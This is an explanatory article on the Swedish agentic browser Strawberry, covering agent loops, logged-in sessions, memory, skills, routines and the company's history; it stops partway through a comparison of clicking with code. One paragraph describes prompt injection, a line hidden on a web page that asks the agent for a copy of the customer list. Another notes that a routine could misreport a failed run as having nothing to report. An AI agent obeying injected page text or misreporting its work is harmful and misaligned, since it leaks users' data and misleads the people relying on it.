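# Strawberry, the Swedish AI browser for non-technical teams

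## What Strawberry is and how an AI browser works

On 26 October 2026, the Stockholm startup Strawberry released version 1.0 of its web browser for macOS and Windows, ending its beta period. The company aims the browser at people in sales, marketing, recruitment and customer service who do not write code, as Stanciuc reported in *Swedish startup Strawberry launches AI browser for non-technical teams* (2026). The browser includes AI assistants that carry out tasks on websites and in business software, which the company calls companions.

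Strawberry is an AI browser, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant that can read pages and act on them for the user. The company prefers the term "agentic browser". It has the usual tabs, bookmarks, downloads and extensions, and people can use it without ever messaging the assistant. The company explains in its documentation that most of the material for office work is already open in the browser, so a built-in assistant saves people from copying text and screenshots into a separate chatbot.

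A salesperson who hopes to sell to Tallby, a made-up company, might need to find out who runs sales there and enter that person's name in the team's customer database. Sales teams call this database a CRM (customer relationship management system), and two common ones are Salesforce and HubSpot. Doing the task by hand takes a few minutes of searching, reading and filling in forms.

### From language model to agent

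A language model is a program that takes in text, and now images too, and produces text in reply. On its own, it can answer a question about Tallby's head of sales only from its training data, which may be out of date or not mention Tallby at all, so it may well give a wrong name. It also can't enter a name into the CRM, because it can only produce text.

An agent is the same model with an ordinary program around it. Developers give the model a list of actions it can request, such as clicking, typing or opening a web address. The model requests an action in a fixed format, the program carries it out in a browser and sends back the result, and the model picks the next action. Google and OpenAI both publish working code for this loop, which Google's developer guide, *Computer use*, divides into four steps.

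To read the page, the program first sends the model the user's request and the current state of the page. In Google's guide, that state is a screenshot. OpenAI also offers developers a version that uses the page's text and a list of its controls. In OpenAI's toy example, a form for visitor badges, the model receives the page's text and a list that includes a text box labelled "Name" and a button labelled "Create badge". A screenshot works for anything a person can see, but with labelled controls the model doesn't have to work out where a button is on the screen.

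Next the model chooses an action. In Google's example of a flight search, the model returns a click at position 450 across and 120 down, and a short note that the click selects the search box.

The program then runs the action. Google's positions use a 1,000 by 1,000 grid laid over the page, so in a window of 1,440 by 900 pixels the program clicks 648 pixels from the left edge and 108 from the top. Because the model only requests the click, the program can check each request before carrying it out. In Google's version, the reply may include a safety label that allows the action, requires the user's confirmation or blocks it.

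Finally, the program waits for the page to load, takes a new screenshot and returns it to the model with the page's address. The model then chooses its next action. The loop ends when the model writes an ordinary answer instead of an action, or when the program reaches a limit, which is 20 responses in one of OpenAI's samples.

For Tallby, a run might go like this:

| Pass | What the model reads | What it requests |
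|---|---|---|
| 1 | The salesperson's request and an empty tab | A web search for Tallby's head of sales |
| 2 | A list of search results | The team page on Tallby's website |
| 3 | The team page, which names Eva Lind as sales director | Tallby's entry in the CRM |
| 4 | The entry, which has no contact person | A click on "Add contact" |
| 5 | An empty form | Typing Eva Lind's name and job title |
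| 6 | The completed form | A click on "Save" |
| 7 | The entry, now with Eva Lind as contact | Nothing more; the model reports that it has finished |

Without pass 7, the agent would have no evidence that the name had reached the database, since a form can reject an entry over one missing field. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to check the saved result before they report success, and the guide's badge script stops with an error unless the page shows a finished badge with the right name. This check doesn't catch mistakes made earlier in the run, so if Tallby's team page is two years old, every pass will work and the CRM will still contain the wrong person.

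Instead of making single clicks, models can also write a short script that combines several actions, with loops and conditions. OpenAI recommends this method for its GPT-6 Astra model. Strawberry says its companions can also run code during agent runs, its term for tasks that a companion works through in several steps.

### Logged-in sessions

Pass 3 of the Tallby run depends on the CRM opening for the agent. It will open if the salesperson has already signed in, because of how websites recognise people.

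A website handles each page request separately, so after a user enters a password, the site needs a way to link later requests to that user. It gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that usually contains a long random code, and the browser sends the cookie back with every later request to that site. During this logged-in session, which lasts until the cookie expires or the user signs out, the site treats any browser that presents the cookie as the user's.

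Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a help page called *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* that explains how people can copy cookies from their everyday browser into a separate one that Claude operates. The cookies keep them signed in there without entering a password again. The import menu labels banking, email and sign-in-provider sites and lists them first so that users can leave them out.

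An agent in the user's own browser doesn't need this copying. When it clicks "Save" in the CRM, the request carries the same cookie as a click by the salesperson, so the CRM gives the agent the salesperson's rights, including any right to delete records. The agent can also open a new tab on any site where the session is still valid, which for an office worker may include email, the calendar and the payroll system. Some sites require a new code or password before a sensitive step, but most clicks need only the cookie.

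OpenAI's former browser Atlas, which the company scheduled to shut down on 9 August 2026, also had a logged-out mode. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes this mode, in which the agent used none of the existing cookies. The agent could have found Eva Lind's name on the public web, but it would have reached only the login page of the CRM.

Keeping passwords away from the model therefore offers only limited protection. Strawberry's *Canonical facts for AI agents*, a page the company wrote for chatbots and search engines, states that passwords, cookies and browsing history stay on the user's device. That would help against a theft from the company's servers, but it does not limit what a companion can do in an open session, because the companion never needs the password. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* made the same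 distinction in August 2026 about OpenAI's new sign-in form, which hides the password from the model but leaves the session open afterwards.

The program around the model has to provide the restraint. According to the company, companions pause for approval before they send emails, publish posts or change records, so the Tallby run would stop before pass 6. Users can also save a permission, and actions of that type may then go ahead without a new request.

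Open sessions also make prompt injection more dangerous. Prompt injection is text in a page, email or file that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. The model receives both the salesperson's request and the words on Tallby's team page as input, and someone could hide a line on that page requesting a copy of the customer list.

### Where the agent runs

How much of the Tallby task an agent can complete depends largely on where it runs. In a plain chat window, the model can use whatever the user pastes or uploads, web search results, and any outside services the user has connected to it. It can probably find Eva Lind, but unless the CRM is connected, the salesperson has to copy her name into it by hand.

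A browser extension is an add-on to a browser the user already has. For example, the permissions listed in Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* let Claude read the text of web pages, click, type, take screenshots, and open, close and switch tabs. The extension works with the accounts the user is already signed in to, and Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* gives updating a CRM as a typical use. The extension could finish the whole Tallby task, as long as Chrome stays open. Anthropic warns that anything visible in a tab where Claude is working ends up in its screenshots and becomes part of the conversation.

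A remote browser opens pages on a provider's computer in a data centre. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one that keeps its own cookies and has no access to the tabs, saved passwords or existing sign-ins on the user's device. It can look up Tallby immediately, but it can't continue in the CRM until the user signs in through a special form, with a second security code if the site requires one. The browser then stays signed in until the session expires, and it can keep working after the user shuts the laptop. Some websites block automated visits from remote browsers, even though the same pages open normally on the user's own computer.

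Strawberry sells an alternative to cloud browser agents, but its *A cloud browser agent works in a remote browser* is fairly candid about the benefits of isolation. An agent in an empty remote browser cannot accidentally access unrelated tabs or accounts, and each run can begin from the same state. The company objects that an empty browser also lacks useful context. For example, a message to Eva Lind that draws on the CRM, an earlier email thread and an open proposal is harder to write when the agent has none of them available.

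Strawberry's companions work in the user's own browser. A companion can work across many tabs at once, and because the salesperson is already signed in, it can go from Tallby's website to the CRM without a new login. Scheduled tasks also run on the user's own computer. However, sessions belong to one browser, so someone who has worked in Chrome for years has to move to Strawberry and needs a session there for each account a companion will use.

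The company insists that its product is not an extension, arguing that a companion drives the browser itself. Its reach differs little from that of Anthropic's extension, which also reads, clicks and types with the user's logins. The larger difference is that Strawberry designs the tabs, downloads and approval requests itself, while the maker of an extension works within the permissions Chrome grants.

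These categories have begun to overlap. Anthropic and OpenAI now include a separate browser in their desktop apps, so the agent works on the user's computer but without the logins from the user's everyday browser. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* directs users to an extension for tasks that need an existing Chrome session.

If an AI browser uses a model that runs in a data centre, it has to send the page to that model before the model can choose an action. OpenAI's guide, for example, says that its toolkit sends page text or screenshots to OpenAI. Strawberry's statement about local storage covers passwords, cookies and history, but not the text that a companion reads.

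### Clicking versus programming interfaces

In passes 4 to 7 of the Tallby run, the agent fills in a form as a person would. Many services also offer a programming interface, or API, a set of commands that other software can send directly. Through the CRM's API, the agent could create a contact with one command, sending the name, job title and company as separate fields, and receive either the new record or an error message. It would not need to find a button, and a page redesign would not disrupt it.

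Strawberry provides this route through connected apps. The user opens the settings, picks a service such as HubSpot or Salesforce and signs in through OAuth, a standard procedure in which the service asks the user for consent and then issues Strawberry its own key. For some services the user pastes in a key instead. Each app gives companions particular tools. Strawberry's *Connected apps overview* lists reading records and writing updates as examples for a CRM. The user can disconnect an app without signing out of the website.

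The company says it has 93 integrations of its own, with 1,257 operations in total, and that users can connect another 1,975 apps through an account. Companions use the logged-in browser session for everything else, including LinkedIn.

When both routes are available, the direct one is usually better. OpenAI advises users of its remote browser to prefer a connected app whenever one can do the job. According to Strawberry's *What's new*, companions now edit Google Sheets and Slides through a direct shortcut instead of a slower series of steps. Strawberry calls the change "noticeably faster" but gives no measurements.

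Agents still click through pages because so much software has no connection they can use. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* lists internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals as examples. The Tallby task would probably use both routes. The agent has to read the team page as a web page, but it can save the name through a connection to the CRM. If the sales team keeps its customers in an old in-house database, the agent has to fill in the form instead.

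### Strawberry's own terms

Strawberry's glossary also names the features around the loop. A companion is an assistant with its own instructions, files and memory, and a team might keep one for sales and another for recruitment. Memory is the facts and preferences that a companion stores and reads in later chats, such as the team's preference for job titles in English. A skill is a set of saved instructions for repeated work, such as the team's rules for adding a contact. A routine starts a task on a schedule or when something happens in an app. For example, the companion could look up the head of sales whenever an email from a new company arrives.

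For larger jobs, a companion can start sub-agents that each handle one part. If the task covered 200 companies instead of just Tallby, several sub-agents could search at the same time. Strawberry charges for this work in credits. Ordinary browsing uses no credits, and the free plan includes 2,000 a month.

Each run also leaves a work trace, a record of its searches, page actions, app commands and questions. If Eva Lind turns out to have left Tallby, the salesperson can look in the trace for the page her name came from.

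## Closed testing and first funding, up to January 2026

Strawberry's founders, Charles Maddock, Arian Hanifi and Sebastian Thunman, made a tool for programmers before they made a browser for office workers. All three wrote software from a young age, according to their biographies on Strawberry's website. Maddock, the chief executive, created an online game called Fishards and began building AI agents full-time when OpenAI released GPT-3.5. Hanifi built a model that predicts how molecules smell. Thunman dropped out of high school to run a startup and later started two more.

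### From Dendrite to Strawberry

The founders' earlier product, Dendrite, was a free toolkit for programmers who wanted their agents to use websites. The programmer described part of a page in ordinary words, such as "The new email button", and the toolkit found and clicked it. In one example from Dendrite's documentation, a few lines of code open Outlook, fill in the recipient, subject and message, and send the email. Another example downloads a month of bank transactions.

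For sites that required a login, the programmer had to type a command to open a browser window, then sign in by hand. Dendrite saved the cookies for its scripts. Strawberry's users can usually skip the manual login step. Dendrite also required Python and access to a language model, so the salesperson in the Tallby example could hardly have used it.

PyPI, a public library of Python software, lists Dendrite under Maddock's account. Thunman called it "our previous product" in a comment on Product Hunt, a website where people vote for new products. Dendrite's last version came out on 8 January 2025, with a notice that active development had ended. On 14 March, Dendrite Systems Inc. applied for an American trademark on the name Strawberry, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2025/031* (2025).

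Published accounts put the company's founding in either 2023 or 2024, perhaps because the founders kept their old company and changed its product. Strawberry's *Privacy Policy* (2026) still names Dendrite Systems, Inc. as the operator and gives Dendrite Systems AB as the Swedish company's former name. AI World's *Strawberry raises $6M to bring AI automation into the browser* (2025) dates the founding to 2024. That fits Dendrite's code repository, which dates from 2 February 2024 according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. It also fits Thunman's remark in *Strawberry Browser is live on Product Hunt!* that the April 2025 launch came "After a year of grinding". The founders may have worked together before they opened the repository, so 2023 remains possible.

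### The case for a browser

The founders were fans of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and noticed that their friends outside programming had nothing like it. In the launch post on Product Hunt, Thunman argued that the browser is to those friends what the code editor is to a programmer. He complained of hours spent moving data between tabs, filling in spreadsheets and writing the same email with small variations.

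Software for automating such chores already existed. Zapier, for example, links apps through rules that the user sets up in advance, such as one that creates a CRM contact from a new web form entry. Thunman objected that each person works in their own way, and that some tasks require context about the person and the job. A fixed rule can copy Eva Lind's name from one field to another, but it can't work out from Tallby's team page which of a dozen people runs sales.

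Maddock gave two more reasons in an interview for *Seeding the Future with Strawberry* (2025), a post by General Catalyst, one of Strawberry's investors. He said that logged-in sessions spare users any setup, and that people find it easier to explain what they want when they and the agent look at the same pages. *AI browser Strawberry raises $6m from General Catalyst and Lovable founder* (Nicol-Schwarz, 2025) also quoted his claim that most people spend 80% of their day in a browser, but gave no source for the figure, which must vary a good deal between occupations.

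One early tester, who worked at the security company Detectify, described on Product Hunt the kind of task the founders had in mind. Detectify had chosen about 500 target customers by size and industry, but its product suits companies that use certain technology and have many systems exposed to the internet. The tester wanted an agent to research each company's technology, find its application security staff on LinkedIn and put the results in a Google Sheet. Two existing automation tools, n8n and Vectorshift, had failed at this, which supports the founders' complaint about ready-made tools. Strawberry completed the first two steps for a few sample companies but left the sheet empty.

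### The pre-beta of April 2025

Strawberry first reached a wider public on 22 April 2025, when the founders let Product Hunt users skip the waiting list for a day. They called this version a pre-beta and offered free use of the paid plan until 1 June. A team member wrote in the comments that the team was just four developers. The launch drew 871 votes and 236 comments, according to hunted.space, which tracks Product Hunt, and the browser came first for the day and the week.

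The team had built the browser on Chromium, the open-source code underneath Chrome. New users met a companion called Lora and could download others at the end of the introductory tour. Each companion had a specific job. For example, Competition Camelia researched rival companies, and Newsletter Noel summarised articles, including paywalled ones that the user could already open. AI World later mentioned Sales Sally, for finding potential customers, and Assistant Astrid, for managing an inbox. Users could also write their own instructions for a companion or build their own.

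Thunman explained on the October launch page, Messina's *Strawberry*, that there were several companions so that each could store information about one type of work, because too much information at once would confuse it. Users could also record their screen to show a companion how to collect data from a page, instead of writing a long explanation.

The main feature was research across many websites. Benjamin Astrand, who answered technical questions for the company on Product Hunt, described a "chief" agent that planned the work and gave each of several smaller agents a narrower goal. The smaller agents reported back, and the chief chose which findings to include in the final answer. For a list of 200 companies, no single agent has to keep track of every page. However, the chief can discard a useful finding before the user sees it.

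Users could interrupt a companion and take over its tab, for example to sign in by hand. According to its release notes of 1 October 2025, Strawberry fixed early faults in these controls, including login windows that failed to appear after a user took over a tab and a stop button that didn't work while a feedback form was open. The same release added a view of a companion's browsing and let users review and edit actions in connected apps before they ran.

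Elsewhere, the early safeguard depended on the agent's own judgement. When someone asked in October what would prevent a wrong click, Thunman replied that the agent would recognise "high impact" actions and ask for approval. It would presumably not ask if it failed to recognise such an action.

### The October beta and the seed round

On 14 October 2025 the company announced a beta for 10,000 users and its first large investment. Thunman said tens of thousands of people were on the waiting list. This second launch ranked third for the day on Product Hunt, with 356 votes and 45 comments by hunted.space's count.

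The beta remained a form of closed testing. Silicon Canals reported free access for the first 10,000 people to sign up, but according to the funding announcement in Startups Magazine, *Strawberry raises $6M and launches agentic AI-powered browser*, early access was limited to selected customers, with more to follow each month. One person who had missed the launch asked on Product Hunt how to get off the waiting list. The browser didn't become available for anyone to download until February 2026.

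The investment was a $6 million seed round, funding that a young company raises to develop its product and find customers. The venture capital firms General Catalyst and EQT Ventures led the round, and founders of the AI companies Lovable and Hugging Face and the database company Supabase also took part. Gustav von Sydow, a partner at EQT Ventures, said the firm had been Strawberry's first investor. In April, the team had told a Product Hunt user who asked about investing that it was "currently not raising".

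Maddock's company planned to spend the money on engineering and design. The sum was modest for the time. Nicol-Schwarz reported that European startups building AI agents had raised €4.7 billion so far that year, compared with €2.7 billion in all of 2024, and that Lovable, also Swedish, had raised $200 million that summer.

General Catalyst said it invested because many people want help with their work without giving their logins to an outside agent. Its post also mentions the Product Hunt awards from April, which the funding announcement presented as a sign of "strong market validation". The awards are weak evidence for that, because anyone can vote for a product without having used it. The comments also vary in quality. One commenter praised Strawberry's support for high-quality audio formats, apparently after confusing the browser with a music player of the same name.

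### What testers reported

The more useful comments came from people who had tried a particular task. One tester asked Competition Camelia to research a company's marketing and supplied two links to its advertisements. Both attempts stopped at around "Batch 3/4". The team admitted on Product Hunt that the research feature had stability problems and said it hoped to release an update within a day or so. Six months later, in the release notes of 22 October, the team announced that chat no longer froze, so this problem or a similar one had outlasted the first fixes.

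Google sign-in failed in two ways. On a Mac, one person's passkey, which replaces a password with a fingerprint, face scan or device code, didn't work, and confirming the login by phone produced a 403 error, meaning the server had refused the request. Thunman replied that the team was working on it. Another tester, after a week with the browser, got a message on Product Hunt's page that Google had temporarily disabled sign-in because it had not yet verified the app. Strawberry's companions depend on the user's accounts, so either fault could keep them from reaching email, calendar and spreadsheets. The release notes first list built-in passkey support on 14 January 2026, almost nine months after the first complaints.

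The Detectify tester also couldn't connect Google Sheets, despite apparently having given permission to edit, and someone else reported a similar error. The team blamed its own servers and hoped to fix the problem within days.

When asked about memory use, the team admitted on Product Hunt that the browser was "pretty RAM and battery intensive" and that this had not been a priority. A browser that uses too much RAM, the computer's working memory, slows down everything else. The company announced large reductions in memory use in December 2025 and again in March 2026, but published no measurements for either. Another tester liked the companions but couldn't leave Chrome because Strawberry didn't support its extensions. Thunman replied that agent features would come first, and extension support took more than a year.

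On Windows, some people couldn't start the browser. Microsoft's SmartScreen filter warned one tester about an unrecognised app, and the antivirus program Kaspersky blocked it for another. Thunman said on Product Hunt that the Windows version was "still experimental" and lacked a signed certificate, which identifies a program's publisher. He said the warning was standard for new publishers and had nothing to do with the program's security. That may well be right, but the browser's intended users are the least able to tell a harmless warning from a real one. In October another tester, on Windows 10, got only an empty white window.

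Privacy questions came up at both launches. Thunman said that page content went to the model providers only when a user sent a companion a message or used an optional memory feature, off by default, that summarised every page the user visited. He recommended turning the feature off before opening sensitive sites. Another tester had noticed that, under the privacy policy, the company's usage data did not "typically" include the content people processed with the AI, and asked whether it sometimes did. The founders did not answer in the thread.

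By October, complaints had shifted somewhat from failures to slowness. One user had a companion copy LinkedIn statistics into a Google Sheet, found it slow, and wanted to follow the agent's steps to check the result. Joel Edholm replied for the company that it was putting quality before speed, and suggested leaving the agent to run in the background. That suggestion only helps people who trust the result without watching, so it didn't address the user's request for a way to check it.

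### Releases for teams

From November, the company added features for groups of colleagues while it continued with repairs. The changes below come from Strawberry's release notes.

| Release | Teams and business use | General use |
|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2025 | Team plans, several accounts for each connected app, credit estimates before a task | Tasks 20 to 30% faster |
| 17 November 2025 | Sharing of companions between colleagues | Better Gmail and Google Sheets connections, export of data tables |
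| 10 December 2025 | Salesforce connection, more control over credit use | Lower memory use |
| 14 January 2026 | Colours to tell work and personal profiles apart | Tab groups, built-in passkey support |
| 22 January 2026 | Better email skills | A home page showing what agents are doing, reports saved as PDFs |

The team plan put colleagues on a single bill, which made the credit estimates more important because an employer could now be paying for research that any team member had started. The Salesforce connection also served teams, since a CRM is normally a shared record and a freelancer may not need one.

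In the October launch post, Thunman listed freelancers among the people the browser was perfect for. By June 2026, the company's privacy policy described the service as for businesses only.

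## Open beta, February to April 2026: memory, skills and routines

Strawberry opened its beta to everyone on 17 February 2026. According to Hyperight's *Stockholm-Based AI Browser Strawberry Moves to Open Beta to Automate Web Workflows*, this followed a year of closed testing. The developers had also moved the browser to a new framework. Earlier that month, the company measured the interface as 78.5% faster and the app's launch as 57% faster.

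In the notes for the open beta, Strawberry told users they could hand over long tasks and "trust that it gets done". Its fixes over the next ten weeks suggest this was premature. Five days after publishing the notes, the company fixed a bug that made stopped agents appear to be running. In March, it rebuilt the software that runs companions' tools and reported fewer stuck sessions. In late April, it removed a "Task completed" notice that had sometimes appeared while a task was still running, which could have led users to close their laptops before the task finished.

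New users now started with a longer introduction. With the user's permission, an agent searched the web for information about them and wrote a profile of their role. According to a Strawberry getting-started guide, the companion also looked at connected apps and asked about the user's daily work. The browser then suggested tasks, and Hyperight's examples were finding sales leads on LinkedIn, updating HubSpot and drafting follow-up emails. A web search can find an old job title or another person with the same name, so the profile is worth checking before a companion relies on it.

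On 22 February, Strawberry made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the default model and called it "noticeably better at complex tasks", but did not publish a comparison. If the model's provider had an outage, the browser would switch to a backup, which the company did not name. Users could choose another model in a companion's advanced settings.

### What "training" a companion means

Stanciuc wrote that users train companions for specific jobs and that, according to the company, these assistants learn how a team works over time. In machine learning, training usually means running a model on large amounts of data to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. Strawberry's documentation instead describes companions using text that the browser saves and later supplies to the model again, and it describes no change to the weights.

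A language model has no record of earlier chats unless a program gives it one. If a salesperson asks for job titles in English, the model can do that for the rest of the chat because the request stays in its input. In a new chat the next day, the model can follow that preference only if Strawberry has saved it and includes it in the new input.

Because the text is separate from the model, a companion can keep its memory when the browser switches to a backup model, though the backup may interpret the same sentence a little differently. A user can also open a saved instruction and correct a wrong line, which nobody can do with a model's weights. Text is also easy to copy, so a colleague can receive a companion with everything its owner has taught it.

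But saved text goes out of date. If Eva Lind leaves Tallby, a memory that names her as sales director stays wrong until someone or something changes it. The model may also overlook or misread a saved instruction, just as it may with a newly typed one.

According to Strawberry's *Memory and skills best practices*, facts and preferences go into memory, and procedures go into skills. For example, a description of a company's ideal customers is a memory, and a method for scoring a possible customer from 1 to 5 is a skill. "Research these 12 companies by Friday" is neither, because it is a single task.

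### Memory

With the open beta, companions began to remember preferences between sessions. Strawberry's *Memory* recommends saving stable information, such as the user's role, writing style, target customers and approval rules. It advises against saving secrets or anything that will soon be outdated. One sample entry tells companions to keep sales messages concise, avoid hype and begin with the customer's likely problem.

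Companion memory differs from the optional memory feature of 2025, which saved a summary of every page a user visited and worked as a searchable history. In an example on Product Hunt, a user could find a page again by asking for the "article about the latest Audi". Companion memory is meant to influence later work, so a wrong entry does more damage.

Some memory is shared with every companion and some belongs to only one, so a recruitment companion doesn't have to read the sales team's customer profile.

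By February users could browse memory in nested folders, and in March the company put memory and skills together in a "Knowledge" tab. By July, each memory file appeared as a card that opened in a text editor. But Strawberry says in its current documentation that the controls can differ between accounts and app versions, and that users can edit the files directly if their setup allows it. Otherwise, they can ask a companion what it remembers and tell it to correct outdated facts.

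That qualifies Maddock's promise in the October launch post, which hunted.space reproduces, that users can "see and edit everything your companion knows and does". Asking the companion is a weaker check than opening the file, because the model may leave something out of its answer.

Strawberry advises users to review memory when their product or customers change, when a companion repeats outdated assumptions, or when the files fill up with repetition and long copied documents. The browser includes a ready-made skill for this cleanup. By November, companions also worked on memory overnight, so an occasional check of the files is more useful because memory can change while nobody is watching. Team members could by then pay for this overnight work with their ChatGPT plan instead of credits.

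### Skills

Skills predate the open beta. In October 2025, Joel Edholm told a Product Hunt user that people could already create their own.

Strawberry's guide *Skills* recommends making a skill from a chat that went well. The user asks for a skill, the companion writes down the steps, inputs, approval points and output format, and the user reviews the draft before saving it. In the guide's example, a competitor analysis, the companion first asks which competitor to study and what decision the user is trying to make. It then reads the competitor's official website, records prices, customers and main claims, and compares them with what it knows about the user's company. Finally, it writes a short briefing with source links and notes on how confident it is.

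The example ends with an instruction to ask before sending messages, signing up for products or using paid tools. This instruction is only text for the model to follow and is separate from Strawberry's permission settings, so a user who relies on it should also check for saved permissions.

A global skill belongs to the user's profile. A companion-specific skill is stored in a folder among that companion's files and appears first in the chat's skill menu. Users can start a chat from a skill or attach it to a routine. They review a skill by opening and editing its text. Since November, one page has listed all of a user's skills and when each was last used, which helps users find forgotten ones.

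A skill preserves mistakes as well as good steps. Strawberry's *AI for repetitive browser work* therefore advises saving a procedure only after it has passed a quality check, and specifying what to leave out and when to stop. If the companion only seemed to do well because the first ten companies were easy, the skill will have the same weakness on the next two hundred.

The format is common among agent products. Mistral's *Reuse work with Skills* describes an open standard, first developed by Anthropic, in which each skill is a folder with a text file of instructions and any other files the agent needs. Strawberry also lets users create the instructions from a chat, which suits people who would never write such a file themselves.

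### Routines

Memory and skills take effect only once a companion starts a task. On 15 March 2026, Strawberry introduced routines, which start tasks without a new message from the user. At first, routines could respond to events in Gmail, Outlook, GitHub and Notion. In one of the company's examples, a routine drafts a reply whenever a client emails.

A routine consists of a trigger, instructions and a companion, as Strawberry's *Put the recurring work on a schedule* explains. The trigger can be a time of day, an interval or an event in a connected app. Advanced users can write a cron expression, a short code that programmers use for schedules such as "every Monday and Thursday at 7". Users can set up a routine by filling in a form or by telling a companion at the end of a successful chat to repeat the work, for example every Tuesday morning. The companion then asks for missing details, such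 as which account to use and which steps need approval.

Each run of a routine opens an ordinary chat, so the user can read what the companion did. The companion can delete that chat if it finds nothing significant. Users can also view a history of all runs, pause a routine, or run a scheduled one immediately.

The history is important because a deleted chat can hide a failure. If a companion checking for overdue invoices runs into an expired login and wrongly concludes that there is nothing to report, the user gets no message, just as on a day without overdue invoices. Strawberry's *Routine best practices* recommends using the history to catch failures, but users have to remember to open it.

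Routines run only while Strawberry is open. If the computer is off or asleep, a scheduled task waits until the user next opens the browser. By contrast, Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes routines for its programming tool, Claude Code, that run on Anthropic's servers and continue after the user closes the laptop. Strawberry's approach keeps the work in the browser where the user is signed in, but it doesn't suit a customer email that needs an answer at night.

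A March update added countdowns before risky actions. In April the company released an update that fixed routines that ran unreliably for people with several profiles, gave routines created from a chat readable names and instructions, and let companions work in folders on the user's computer.

Each run makes its own call to an AI model, so the company suggests combining related work. A single routine for new emails could recognise receipts, record the amounts, file the attachments and draft a note to the bookkeeper, so the model would need to read each email only once. Several routines can also use the same skill, in which case any improvement or mistake made in the skill affects all of them.

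### Do companions improve with use?

In the notes it lists under 26 May 2026, Strawberry claimed that routines could now remember what they had done in earlier runs and learn from the results, and that skills would "auto-improve from concrete evidence during runs". Before then, the user had to notice a better method and ask the companion to save it.

The company did not explain what counts as evidence or how a companion decides to change a skill. Most likely, the companion edits the saved text after a run. If a website has moved its price list, for example, the companion could replace the old location with the new one. It could also draw the wrong lesson, such as treating a user's silence as success when the user accepted three weak results because of a deadline.

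Users at the October launch praised the memory. One commenter quoted by hunted.space said they no longer had to explain the background of a task each time. That is plausible, and it would save time even if the work got no better. Showing that the work improves would require a comparison, such as running the same searches with a skill's first version and its version after twenty runs, using the same model. Strawberry has not published such a comparison, so if a companion works better in May than in February, nobody can tell whether the cause is its saved text or a newer model and a rebuilt agent.

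### A recruiter's morning search

Suppose Tallby wants to hire an account manager for Eva Lind's sales team. Tallby's recruiter asks a companion to find candidates on LinkedIn, and it returns twelve people, several of whom have only sold to consumers. The recruiter replies that candidates need three years' experience selling software to businesses and must speak Swedish.

The second list is better, but it includes two people Tallby interviewed last month. Another person has "software sales" in their profile headline, but their work history shows only a short internship. The recruiter tells the companion to read the full work history and check each name against Tallby's recruitment system, and the third list is usable.

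The recruiter saves the first correction in the recruitment companion's memory because it concerns the job. The second concerns the method, so it goes into a skill called "Candidate search". The skill's instructions are to read each work history, remove people already in the system, return up to ten names, each with a link and a reason, and contact nobody. Finally, the recruiter creates a routine for 8 o'clock every weekday.

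Strawberry hasn't published the exact text it sends to the model at the start of a run. Based on its documentation, the material for this search would be roughly as follows.

| What the companion reads | Contents | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine instructions | Use "Candidate search" for the account manager post and report only new matches | An edit to the routine |
| Skill | The steps for reading profiles, removing known people and presenting the list | An edit by the recruiter or, since the May release, possibly by the companion |
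| Companion memory | Three years of business software sales; Swedish | An edit by the recruiter or the companion |
| Shared memory | What Tallby sells and where its offices are | An edit that affects every companion |
| Record of earlier runs, since the May release | People the companion has already reported | Each new run |
| Current pages and app data | LinkedIn profiles and the recruitment system | Changes made by other people |

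The table doesn't include the original chat or its two corrections. If the recruiter had corrected the lists without saving anything, Tuesday's search could have repeated the first day's mistakes.

Suppose that in the third week Eva Lind decides to accept candidates who speak Norwegian, and tells the recruiter by email. The routine doesn't include that email, so the companion goes on rejecting Norwegian speakers every morning. The lists still look sensible, and nothing in them shows the recruiter that candidates are missing. The recruiter can correct the search by adding one line to the companion's memory, but has to think of doing so.

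The criteria are also hard to classify as either a stable fact or a temporary task, because they become misleading once the post is filled, especially if the next vacancy is also in sales. The recruiter could instead put them in the routine's instructions and delete them with it. Either way, the companion produces a list of suggestions, and Strawberry tells users to review hiring decisions themselves.

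### Compared with fixed rules

Rule-based automation, such as the Zapier rules that Thunman criticised in 2025, handles a different part of this work well. Tallby could set up a rule that creates an entry in the recruitment system for each completed application form and then sends a confirmation, following the same steps every time.

Such a rule would be hard to write for the LinkedIn search, because a programmer would have to anticipate the variations in candidates' profiles. One suitable candidate may have the title "commercial lead" and mention software only in the description of an old job, while another may write the whole profile in Swedish. The companion can read the descriptions and compare them with criteria that the recruiter explains in ordinary sentences.

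In exchange, the recruiter gives up some predictability. The companion might accept a borderline candidate on Monday and reject an almost identical one on Tuesday. When a field disappears, a fixed rule often stops with an error. A companion may find the information another way, or it may misread the new page and continue, which is harder to notice than an error message. Each run also uses credits because it calls a model, even on mornings without a new candidate.

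Strawberry's advice on scheduled work reduces this freedom again. Its *Can AI browse the web on a schedule* recommends specifying which pages to check, such as five competitors' price lists, and which changes to report, such as new annual discounts or removed features. A request for "anything changed" produces too many alerts. For Tallby, the recruiter should write "three years of selling software to businesses" instead of "relevant experience", though the companion still has to judge whether a particular job counts.

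## The rebuilt agent, May to August 2026: writing code instead of clicking

Strawberry's next large release replaced the agent inside every companion with a new one called Agent 2.0. The company now dates the release to 26 May 2026, though an earlier version of its release history gave 17 July. According to Strawberry, the old agent would click through a hundred pages of search results one at a time, while the new one writes code that collects them together. The April release had already let companions gather information from several web addresses in one step.

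Other developers were making the same change. In June, Cloudflare's *Agents SDK improves browser automation, code execution, and recovery* (2026) introduced a browser tool that the model controls by writing code instead of choosing from a fixed list of actions. The idea goes back at least to CodeAct, a research system from 2024. Agents also seem to default to writing code. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that they wrote programs even to make slides and graphics, which people usually make by eye and with a mouse.

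### The same list by clicking and by code

Suppose the salesperson who found Eva Lind wants 200 more companies like Tallby, and a trade directory lists them on 20 pages.

If the companion works by clicking, it reads the first page, copies ten names and web addresses, requests a click on "Next", waits, and reads the second page. It needs at least 20 rounds with the model, which has to write out all 200 rows itself. If the companion handled each page correctly 98% of the time, for example, it would get all 20 right in only about two runs out of three.

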